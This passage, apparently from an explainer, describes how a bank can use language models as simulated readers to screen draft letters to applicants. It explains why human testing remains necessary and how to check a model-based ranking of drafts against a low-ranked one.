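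The third check works because these models read better than people do. If a model that scores 97% on a reading test can't find an answer in the letter, an applicant probably can't either. If the model does find it, the bank has learned only that the information is there. A high readability grade is a weaker signal. It is a reason to check the wording, but a letter that defines a long word may still be clear.

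These checks are not enough to approve a letter, because they don't record what an applicant concludes from it. Yang, Du and Hu (2019) likewise note in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers typically need people to measure how useful an explanation is.

If many drafts pass, a simulated reader can help choose which ones to test on people. Soós and colleagues used theirs to select news articles, and people learned more from those than from articles chosen by a strong baseline method. But ranking the drafts this way could rule out the letter that applicants would have understood best. The bank can check for this by including one low-ranked draft in the human test. If applicants do as well with it as with the top-ranked drafts, the bank should stop using the ranking.
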